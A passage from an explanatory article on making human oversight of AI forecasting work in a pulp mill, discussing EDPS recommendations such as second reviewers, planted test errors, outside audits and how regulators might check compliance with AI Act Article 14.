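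Some of the proposals need adapting for a plant. The EDPS suggests that a second person review critical decisions. If two operators each independently catch 30% of wrong forecasts, together they catch 1 − 0.7², or 51%. But two operators looking at the same screen will tend to miss the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. A process engineer who checks the wood supply would probably add more than a second operator, but is usually not available at night.

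Airport security staff stay alert partly because software inserts images of weapons into their X-ray scans and then tells them whether they spotted them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends similar tests for other overseers. On a working pulp digester, a fake forecast could lead an operator to overcook real pulp, so a mill should run the test on a simulator or reveal it before anyone changes a setting.

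The EDPS also recommends regular outside audits, citing the example of a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Auditors found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Like a count of overrides, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing which recommendations were wrong and which the police rejected.

Regulators will face the same difficulty when they enforce the AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists and that operators attended a course, but would need to test the operators with wrong outputs to find out whether they notice when to press it. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a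 guide to Article 14, which may help companies prepare.
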